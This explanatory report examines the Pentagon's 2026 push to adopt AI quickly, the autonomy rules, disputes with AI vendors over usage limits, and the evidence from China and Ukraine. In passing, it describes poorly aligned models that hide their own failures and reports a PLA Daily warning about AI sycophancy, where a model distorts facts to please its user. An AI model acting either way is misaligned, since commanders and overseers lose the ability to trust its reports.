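# Military AI in the United States: the Pentagon's push for speed and the dispute over safeguards

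## What the military uses AI for, and what a safeguard is

In 2026 the civilian leaders of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) told the armed forces to build artificial intelligence (AI) into everything they do, and a dispute followed over what limits it needs. The news agency AP reported that May that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pressing for AI on the battlefield and rejecting models that come with limits on lawful military use, while Adm. Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that troops have to be "very careful" about bringing AI into lethal operations. The department has also used the name Department of War in official documents since September 2025.

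The contrast is partly due to people describing different uses of AI. At the same conference, officials from Bradley's command talked mostly about AI taking over routine tasks, while a Pentagon official told AP about tools that find targets faster. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said both descriptions are true.

### Office work, intelligence and warfighting

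The Department of War's January strategy (2026) sorts AI projects into enterprise, intelligence and warfighting. "Enterprise" means office work. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the example of a yearly report he owes Congress. He said it would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, but a model that has all the source papers can draft it in five (Fortune, 2026). Staff do such work on GenAI.mil, a platform that offered Google's Gemini before the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). More than two million people used it in a single week in September, according to an official cited by Graham (2026). The Pentagon has about three million staff, so the platform is already ordinary office software.

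The military uses AI in intelligence work. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress that his troops used AI "bots" during the 2026 war with Iran to turn top secret material into versions at the lower "secret" level within seconds. This made the material easier to share with drone operators.

Warfighting covers planning and carrying out attacks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said the Pentagon used AI heavily to plan strikes on Iran. He said planners now ask the software what to attack, what to attack it with, and how to put the strikes together, rather than only how to destroy a single target.

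These categories of use overlap. Conley's bots did what amounts to clerical work, but the documents they worked on went to drone operators in a war. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini) can draft a report to Congress and also summarise intelligence on a possible target. A rule about the model therefore has to work for uses whose worst errors differ greatly in severity.

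### From finding a target to striking it

The kill chain is the military's term for the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. US doctrine usually counts six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For example, a drone camera, satellite or radio intercept might pick up something that could be a mobile missile launcher. Analysts then fix it by confirming what it is and exactly where it is, and sensors track it if it drives off. In the targeting step, planners work out whether they may lawfully strike it and whether they should, choose a weapon and check who else is nearby. A commander approves or refuses the engagement, which is the strike itself. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, and if the launcher survived, the chain starts again.

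Software can help at every step. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses widely, helps mainly with the steps before the strike by combining intelligence feeds and managing lists of targets. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record in March 2026, which gives it a settled place in the Pentagon's plans. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning that it sorts information or proposes actions and a person decides.

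The Pentagon's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can select and engage targets with no more input from an operator. Such weapons are older than the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy enemy radars, arguably met the definition in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

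Most of the argument about frontier models is about decision support, for a fairly simple reason. These models read, write and analyse, so their military value so far lies in documents, intelligence and plans. They can work through masses of data and help troops identify likely targets, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes. (The split isn't perfectly clean. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also fought the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons.)

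The existing rules were mostly written for weapons. Directive 3000.09 expressly excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", along with cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. A program that drafts a strike list for an officer to approve therefore falls outside the directive's testing and review requirements, even if the officer approves nearly everything on the list. The law of war and the rules of engagement still bind the officer.

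There are two proposals for closing this gap. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would make the Pentagon write rules for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, which includes software that only advises. CSIS argues that the directive's definition already depends on what a system does, so software that picks targets and commands a group of drones should count as a weapon in its own right. As worded, though, the definition covers only systems that can select and engage targets without a person, so a tool that only makes recommendations would still fall outside it.

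### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about autonomous weapons usually describe the human's role in relation to a "loop" of decisions. A human in the loop must approve each engagement. A human on the loop supervises the weapon and can stop it, but it doesn't need approval to proceed. When the human is out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets and nobody can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases, in order, to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Operator-supervised weapons formally count as autonomous because they can fire without a person's approval.

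The same drone can fit more than one of these categories. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can run a whole mission by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, which Just Security cites, an operator in practice makes the final decision on each target. The category therefore depends as much on the settings and procedures the armed forces choose as on the hardware.

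"In the loop" can also mean less than it seems to. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected and time the shot, so long as the operator keeps control over the selection. The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, with a single decision. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive is unclear on whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

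Its central requirement is looser than any of the loop phrases. A weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. Nor does a person have to approve every strike. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a defined area for a defined time, knowing how it behaves there, could satisfy the standard without seeing any individual target. The US government has deliberately kept "appropriate" vague. A 2018 white paper called it a flexible term that can change meaning with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within one weapon.

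Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this. It defines weapons that need no further human input and sets out how senior officials can approve them. The official may still have described practice accurately, since Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon.

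The policy dates from November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued the first version of the directive. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that its purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that nobody meant to attack. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable ("governable" includes being able to switch off a system that misbehaves). It set up a chief digital and AI office in December 2021. In January 2023 it revised the directive but kept its core unchanged, according to the Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). That November the State Department issued a political declaration on responsible military AI, which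 58 states had endorsed a year later, and in October 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum on AI in national security. Congress mostly asked for information. According to the Congressional Research Service, defence acts for fiscal years 2024 to 2026 required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, deliver a yearly report on autonomous weapons through 2029, and notify Congress of any waiver.

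President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. No new version was public by early December, so people still argue over the 2023 text.

### Five kinds of safeguard

"Safeguard" means several things in this dispute, and people who favour one kind may oppose another. Suppose an officer wants a model to choose targets and order strikes with nobody checking. Five safeguards might prevent this, and different people control each one.

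- Limits trained into a model: a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests. The vendor controls this, and the Pentagon's main remedy is to buy a different model or ask for a special version. After delivery the vendor has less freedom. NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval.
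- Contract terms: a vendor's usage policy lists what a customer may not do with its model. The vendor and the Pentagon both have to agree to the terms, so each can walk away. The January strategy told acquisition officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, which would leave the vendor no limits of its own beyond the law.
- Testing before use: trials can show that a system fails too often in the conditions where troops would use it. For weapons, the armed services run the trials, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees testing during development, and the director of operational test and evaluation sets the standards for realistic trials. Vendors test their models too, but the Pentagon decides whether a result is good enough to field something.
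- Command procedures: commanders decide who must approve an action and which checks come first. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank of Army Cyber Command described this in October 2026, in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. His staff watch how AI agents perform and decide, task by task, what the agents may do alone. At that point a human was still in the loop for all of the work. Eubank expects to loosen this as the agents improve, and nothing in his account suggests that he would need a vendor's permission.
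- Law: Congress passes statutes, the president signs them and courts interpret them, while the law of war binds the United States through treaties and custom. Directive 3000.09 does not belong here, although people often talk as if it did. It is Pentagon policy, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

The first two of these give a private company a say, while the others leave the decision to different parts of the government. So when Hegseth rejects a vendor's restrictions, he isn't necessarily rejecting tests or human approval, and an officer who wants more of both may still oppose giving a company a veto. If the vendor's limits are removed, more depends on whether testing, command procedures and law work.

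### Who decides

Hegseth, as secretary, sets the Pentagon's AI strategy and is responsible for updating the directive. Under him, Michael is in charge of research and engineering. In October 2026, Michael ordered a study of how the Pentagon could run more commercial AI on classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. The chief digital and AI office has also reported to him since August 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Michael therefore oversees much of the push to adopt AI and part of the testing that might slow it.

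The Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. Trump had ordered agencies in September to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term changes no regulations and marks no technical milestone. Cameron Stanley leads the office, which runs the Maven programme. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who manages Maven day to day, and that the office had removed most of its officials from its website.

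The people who use these systems in war mostly serve under the combatant commands. There are 11, each responsible for a part of the world or a particular task, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Bradley's Special Operations Command is one of them. Directive 3000.09 requires their commanders to use autonomous weapons only in ways consistent with how the weapons were designed, tested and approved. In September 2026 Hegseth announced another command, for autonomous warfare. It is still a plan, with a target date of October 2027, and its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

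OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply frontier models, while firms such as Palantir and Anduril build the military systems around sensors, targets and weapons. Anthropic was also a supplier until the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk (a finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds), ended its $200 million contract and turned to its rivals. Anthropic sued, AP reported. A model maker may know its model well but see little of how an operator uses it on a classified network.

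Congress acts mainly through the yearly National Defense Authorization Act, which its armed services committees draft. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate committee approved rules for autonomous weapons and military AI that stress human judgment, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over the committees on January 3, 2027. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Senator Jack Reed, who helped introduce the language that much of the Senate text follows, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

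## The Pentagon leadership's case for speed

Hegseth made the leadership's case in the Department of War's January strategy, a six-page memo to senior officials and commanders dated January 9, 2026. He called military AI a race and ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The department issued two related memos the same day. One reorganised the Pentagon's main data platform and the other made Michael the department's only chief technology officer, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, an alert for defence contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight.

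### The January 2026 memo

Hegseth started seven "pace-setting projects" to show the rest of the department how fast AI work can go. Several involve AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain |
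| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster simulations of combat against enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons within hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replacing "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure" (Hegseth explained little more) |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Leading commercial models for all three million staff, at every classification level |
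| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | A standard way to build and deploy agents for office work |

Each project has one leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Michael. The intended users had to give a first demonstration within six months, by early July. Every service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to pick at least three projects of its own to follow the first ones. The chief digital and AI office ranks the efforts by speed and impact, and whether a tool keeps its funding depends largely on its measured usage and mission impact. Officials who refuse that office's requests for data must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days.

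Hegseth also wants troops to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He told the AI office to agree on a delivery schedule with vendors that meets this deadline, and he made meeting it a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. The 30 days have to cover security approval, installation and any testing the Pentagon does.

Hegseth's wording on testing is a bit ambiguous. He told officials to eliminate "blockers to" several things, including data sharing, security authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. Read literally, this could mean obstacles to testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing rules among such policies. He told officials to weigh such trade-offs "as if we were at war". In a speech at SpaceX's headquarters three days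 later, Hegseth said the department now treated these barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez's report for the department, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

A monthly Barrier Removal Board under Michael enforces this. It can waive any non-statutory requirement, meaning any Pentagon rule that Congress did not write into law. On its face, that authority covers Directive 3000.09, though Hegseth's memo doesn't mention the directive and the Pentagon has to notify Congress if it waives it. Hegseth was still looking for rules to remove in October, when he told an Army conference, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away," according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026).

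Under the heading "responsible AI", Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave acquisition officials 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Holland & Knight expected this to create tension with AI companies' usual safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies, and suggested that some companies might need a separate product for the military.

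In his speech, Hegseth defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and within the law. He said the days of "equitable AI" were gone, which drops one of the Pentagon's five AI principles from 2020. His definition also left out reliability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off, although he didn't say he was withdrawing those three principles.

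In the memo, Hegseth gave a general rule for weighing risks, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. A poorly aligned model might finish a task in a way nobody wanted, or hide that it had failed. Hegseth did not define the word or estimate the size of either risk. He also applied the rule to all seven projects alike, which seems like its weakest part, because speed could easily be worth the risk in office work but not in the kill chain. If a model on GenAI.mil drafts a bad memo, someone can rewrite it, and a year's delay would waste a great deal of staff time. An agent in the Agent Network, however, could put the wrong building on a list of targets.

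### Four premises

Hegseth, Michael and Stanley have defended the policy in many speeches and interviews. Their argument comes down to roughly four premises:

1. Rivals, above all China, are racing to put AI into their armed forces.
2. The side that learns and adapts faster wins wars.
3. Delay costs lives, because troops go without tools that would protect them.
4. Elected leaders answer for the use of force, so vendors should not add limits of their own to the law.

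Unlike the others, the premise about elected leaders is a reason to refuse a vendor's restrictions rather than a reason to move quickly. Someone could accept it and still want a year of testing before each new model reaches a headquarters.

Michael has argued most directly that delay gets people killed. *Pentagon's chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (WTOP News, 2026) describes a podcast in which he imagined the United States having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might not be able to make out the target, while an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space. He also asked who could oppose a laser that shoots down drones by itself over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

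Probably very few people would oppose this kind of base defence, but Directive 3000.09 already exempts it from extra senior review, as long as an operator supervises the weapon and it fires at objects and not at people. The example shows that autonomy can save lives, but not that the existing rules stop it from doing so. It also isn't obvious that intercepting a missile or a drone requires a frontier model, since both jobs call for fast software that does one thing. Michael was more careful in the podcast than Hegseth was in the memo, saying that the military was working out procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

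He made the case about accountability at a technology summit in March. According to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*, he had found dozens of restrictions in AI contracts from the Biden years, including one against planning operations that might lead to explosions. He feared that a model could stop in the middle of an operation if an operator broke the terms. The Pentagon would not let one company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", he said. In August he compared AI models to aircraft. As NDTV Profit's *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'* reported, Michael said that the Pentagon decides where to fly a plane it buys from Boeing. (Anthropic has said that it accepts the Pentagon's authority over military decisions and never objected to a particular operation.)

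This argument has considerable merit, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. But it relies on Congress having set limits, and so far many of the limits on military AI are Pentagon policies that Hegseth can rewrite. The premise also gives Congress a strong claim to set stricter limits, and Hegseth and Michael would struggle to object on the grounds they use against vendors.

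The leadership does want companies to have some role in military policy. Hegseth chose SpaceX founder Elon Musk, Anduril founder Palmer Luckey and former House speaker Newt Gingrich to lead a study of future warfare called Project Meridian, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Their report is due on January 28, 2027. SpaceX and Anduril both sell to the Pentagon. But Michael vowed to use tools such as export controls if AI developers don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

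### Is China racing?

China is trying to put more AI into its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In late July 2026 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that the PLA should strengthen its use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system", according to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). Some officers want to go well beyond drones. Maj. Gen. Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's army engineering university, wrote in a leading Chinese defence journal that algorithms should draw up optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the article, also reports that at least seven university laboratories that support the PLA have tried to get advanced Nvidia chips.

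The argument for speed also depends on the United States losing something important if it spends longer on testing, and the evidence for that is thinner. Pentagon leaders think they are ahead. Hegseth wrote that the military must build on its "lead". MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported that Stanley said in September that the US technology sector "is ahead" and would stay ahead. A lead can shrink, but a few more weeks of trials are less risky for a country that is ahead than for one that is behind.

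*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner heads, reviews 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics. These experts saw AI as a rare chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, and many worried that the PLA was still behind. The articles predate most of what frontier models can now do, so they are weak evidence about 2026 but more useful for showing what the experts worried about. CSET's *Key Takeaways China's Military AI Roadblocks* lists doubts about whether the PLA could build trustworthy AI, and concern over its weak standards and its testing practices.

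Worries about control have become more common since. The author of War on the Rocks' *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* searched more than 145,000 articles in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper. The number that expressly gave human commanders the final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. That is a 3.4-fold rise, while AI coverage as a whole grew about 2.6-fold, so the message spread faster than the subject. (The author identified these articles by searching for set phrases and did not sort them by hand.)

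PLA Daily has also raised practical problems. In June it warned of a "severe threat" from AI sycophancy, where a model distorts the facts to suit what its user already believes, Liu reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. China's defence ministry went further after reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted access to AI. A spokesperson warned of "technological runaway" and said weapons must stay under human control, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*.

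The ministry's statement was aimed at the United States and is poor evidence of Chinese practice. The newspaper articles are better evidence because they address the PLA's own officers, but they also serve the Communist Party's interest in keeping command in trusted hands. That interest could push China toward or away from AI-enabled command. Xi has removed five of the six members he appointed to the top military commission in 2022, and the War on the Rocks essay argues that he hopes machines will make up for commanders he doesn't trust. Nouwens writes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that if the PLA does move to AI-enabled command, outsiders will understand less about how it makes decisions, and the risk of escalation will probably grow.

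The race with China is real. But in the same July speech in which Xi called for more AI, he also called for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation", so the race doesn't mean that Chinese leaders see testing as an obstacle.

### What Ukraine's drone war shows

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence for the view that wars are decided by how fast a military learns. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, The Straits Times reported, and Ukraine turned to them because it had less armour and fewer aircraft than Russia. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says a drone is sometimes outdated before the military has finished buying it. A military that needs years to approve a design would do badly in such a war.

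Ryan (2026), in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes Brovdi and argues that soldiers and manufacturers have to develop equipment together, and that many Western armed forces have been too arrogant to learn this from Ukraine. Hegseth made a similar point in September, when he said that the military needs a system built to adapt and that the lesson of Ukraine was not that one type of drone wins wars.

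Most of this evidence concerns cheap drones and has little to do with frontier models. People fly many of these drones remotely, and AI matters most when jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, because it can let the drone finish the attack alone. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (War on the Rocks, 2025), by a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09, gives this as one reason for updating the policy in 2023. It also argues that officials hold back useful weapons because they wrongly believe the directive bans them, which gives Hegseth's complaint about bureaucracy some support from a Biden-era official.

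This kind of software has to run on a small, cheap aircraft and do a narrow job. The war in Ukraine therefore gives good reason to buy drones quickly, let units modify them, and put some autonomy on board. It is much less relevant to whether a new general-purpose model should reach classified networks within 30 days. The 2026 war with Iran is a closer case, since US planners used Claude in it.

### Unreliable systems also lose wars

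Some critics accept that the military is in a race but still disagree with the memo. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call much of the Pentagon's removal of barriers overdue but object to the 30-day deadline. They point out that older military AI did one task and stayed the same after testing, while a generative model does many tasks and keeps changing. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, they argue, operators will learn not to trust it and will work around it in the field, so the Pentagon will gain nothing from fielding it quickly. They add that military advantage depends more on how widely a force adopts a technology than on who gets it first.

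*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) is by two scholars at the National Defense University, the Pentagon's college for senior officers. They argue that competitive pressure can lower an organisation's tolerance for "deep evaluation", even as AI comes to shape which options commanders see. They agree that AI can make operations faster and more effective.

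PLA Daily has described the same problem in China's military. In May, according to Tiền Phong's Vietnamese report *Trung Quốc thừa nhận tình trạng binh sĩ không biết dùng*, it complained that some units didn't trust their new equipment and that others stored it away like treasure. It warned that poor integration of people and equipment could even lead to defeat. The newspaper didn't name the units or estimate how common the problem was. It recommended more training and more use of the equipment, which would fit Hegseth's argument about as well as the critics'.

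The leadership has given two answers. Stanley's came in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a slowdown. Stanley accepted that AI carries risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". That responds to calls for slower AI development but doesn't really address the argument of Kane and Chaudhry, who want the Pentagon to adopt AI more widely and build the means to evaluate it.

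In the memo, Hegseth proposed to find out what works through "continuous field experimentation," in which the military gives operators the tools, collects their feedback within days, and sends out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. The leaders of Project Agincourt, which is preparing a new command for autonomous warfare, were more specific in an October message to industry, published in The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*. They wrote, "Urgency does not excuse imprecision," and promised that the military would use evidence from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut.

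Whether field experience improves a system depends on how easily users can see its failures. A drone crew usually knows within minutes that its drone missed, and a miss loses one cheap aircraft. An officer who asks a model to summarise intelligence may never learn that it left out an important report. Field experience could therefore improve a drone every week while omissions in intelligence summaries go uncorrected for months. For decision support, someone has to compare the model's output with the right answer, as formal evaluation does.

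### Office AI spread quickly

GenAI.mil is the leadership's clearest success. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and more than a million people had used it by early February (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In May, Michael put the number of AI users at 1.5 million, up from about 80,000 a year earlier (Smith, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, 2026). By July, the platform had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026).

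The September figures are inconsistent. On September 22 James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform, about half a million of them nearly every day. Harper (2026) reported this in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* on September 23. That day, Stanley claimed up to two million users a week, which is higher than Mazol's total. Mazol's total matches the July figure, so he may have been using an old number.

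Use of GenAI.mil has grown enormously, partly because the Pentagon "mandated the use" of it, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*. User counts are also weak evidence of military value. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users found the platform handy for memos, slides and award packages, but some doubted that it was a "military force multiplier". Nichols (2026), an enthusiast who runs dozens of AI agents as a hobby, thinks the adoption is great. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, he says he wants the military to organise agents under commanders and qualify them on real missions, much as it does with people.

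The Pentagon has had trouble meeting its own deadlines. Hegseth said on January 12 that Grok would join GenAI.mil that month, and the department announced ChatGPT on February 9. Staff could use both from August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), though MeriTalk had described Grok as already on the platform in February. ChatGPT arrived "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*) and only for unclassified work. Adding a new vendor is harder than updating an existing vendor's model, so this isn't a direct test of the 30-day rule, but it suggests that security checks continued to slow deployment after Hegseth had declared war on blockers.

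Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and had said nothing about their status. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me," Stanley said in September, mainly because the Pentagon and industry lack the computing capacity to run it all, a shortage that waiving rules cannot fix. He wanted the department to be "more deliberate" about matching models to tasks.

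### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command to bring drones and robotic systems into all the armed forces faster. He wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning it could buy equipment and manage careers much as the Army or Navy does. Most combatant commands only employ the forces the services give them. Project Agincourt is the path to the command, and Owen West, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser lead the project through an existing Pentagon office for unmanned systems.

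That office can already recommend where money should go and try out a new way of buying equipment that brings together operators, developers and manufacturers. National Law Review expects it to be the main influence on the Pentagon's autonomy policy for the next few years, whatever happens to the command. The next day, the Army's acting secretary ordered a new Army command for autonomous systems and set fiscal year 2028 as the target for fielding, among other things, autonomous fires and combat vehicles.

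The president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests, but with narrower powers to buy equipment.

A Pentagon memo published on December 3 directs officials to work with Congress during December on the command's legal authorities and to choose a leader for the president to nominate by early January, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Support for the command in the final defence bill is doubtful, as the headline suggests. Defense One's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (2026) had already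 identified money as a possible obstacle in October.

### The request for $50 billion

Hegseth told the Army conference on October 14 that he wanted a one-time investment of roughly $50 billion in autonomous and robotic systems. He expected the military to handle hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions in later years. For comparison, an Army programme announced in December 2025 would spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years.

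The Pentagon's regular budget request for fiscal year 2027 also has $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance. Military Times treats Hegseth's figure as separate but notes that the budget documents don't settle whether the two overlap. The breakdown of the $53.6 billion gives an idea of the priorities:

- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems
- $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones
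- $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy"
- $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel

Only about 8% of this money would go to the item that mentions autonomy. Most of the money would buy the kind of hardware for which there is good evidence from Ukraine.

Hegseth may not get his $50 billion, which is part of a $350 billion request that the administration wants Congress to pass through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that the House budget resolution allowed just $60 billion for defence, mostly for munitions and the cost of current conflicts. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the full bill "is not going to happen" and suggested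 that a version of around $100 billion had better prospects, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill 'Not Going To Happen'*.

Defense Daily's *Rogers Won't Seek Waiver To Retain Top GOP Spot On HASC* reports that Senate appropriators have moved nearly $69 billion of the request, about a fifth of the total, into the regular defence bill. By early December reconciliation no longer appeared viable, and Republicans lose control of both chambers in January. According to ExecutiveGov, Michael has said that if Congress refuses the money, the Pentagon would consider giving up some of its more expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for cheap drones and other autonomous systems.

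## What commanders and former officers ask for

Serving officers have said much less in public about military AI than Hegseth and Michael have. The fullest remarks probably came from Adm. Frank Bradley on May 19, 2026, at SOF Week, a special operations convention in Tampa, Florida. The Department of War's *Special Ops Convention Convenes Under 'Peace Through Strength' Strategy* (2026) puts attendance at more than 29,000 people, in person and online. White and Schogol (2026) report in *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop,’* that Bradley was near the end of a wide-ranging panel when the moderator asked about AI that finds targets for his troops, and called it a "holy grail".

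### Bradley in Tampa

Bradley answered that the military needed "a reality check". Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026) reports him saying that very few, if any, of the systems on today's battlefields used "true AI at the edge", meaning AI that runs on the drone or weapon itself rather than in a distant data centre. He did not doubt that such systems were possible. AP reported that he can see a future in which AI determines what to hit, so long as people are confident that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

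He committed more firmly to always having "a human in the loop of that delivery of violence" and to keeping the military's current trials and standards for new technology in place for AI. His own command tests its AI tools before troops get them.

The promise of a human in the loop is less clear than it sounds. Bradley compared AI to earlier weapons, from the sling to the machine gun and the Tomahawk cruise missile. He said that whoever threw the first stone had to be confident it would hit the intended target. With a stone or a Tomahawk, a person picks the target, so that confidence is about accuracy, but a weapon that picks its own target must also recognise the right thing to hit.

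If Bradley meant that a person will approve every target, he promised more than Directive 3000.09 requires. If he meant that a commander will always decide whether to send the weapon, his promise would allow weapons that choose their own targets. White and Schogol favour the stricter reading, since they report him insisting that his command doesn't let computers order or carry out lethal actions.

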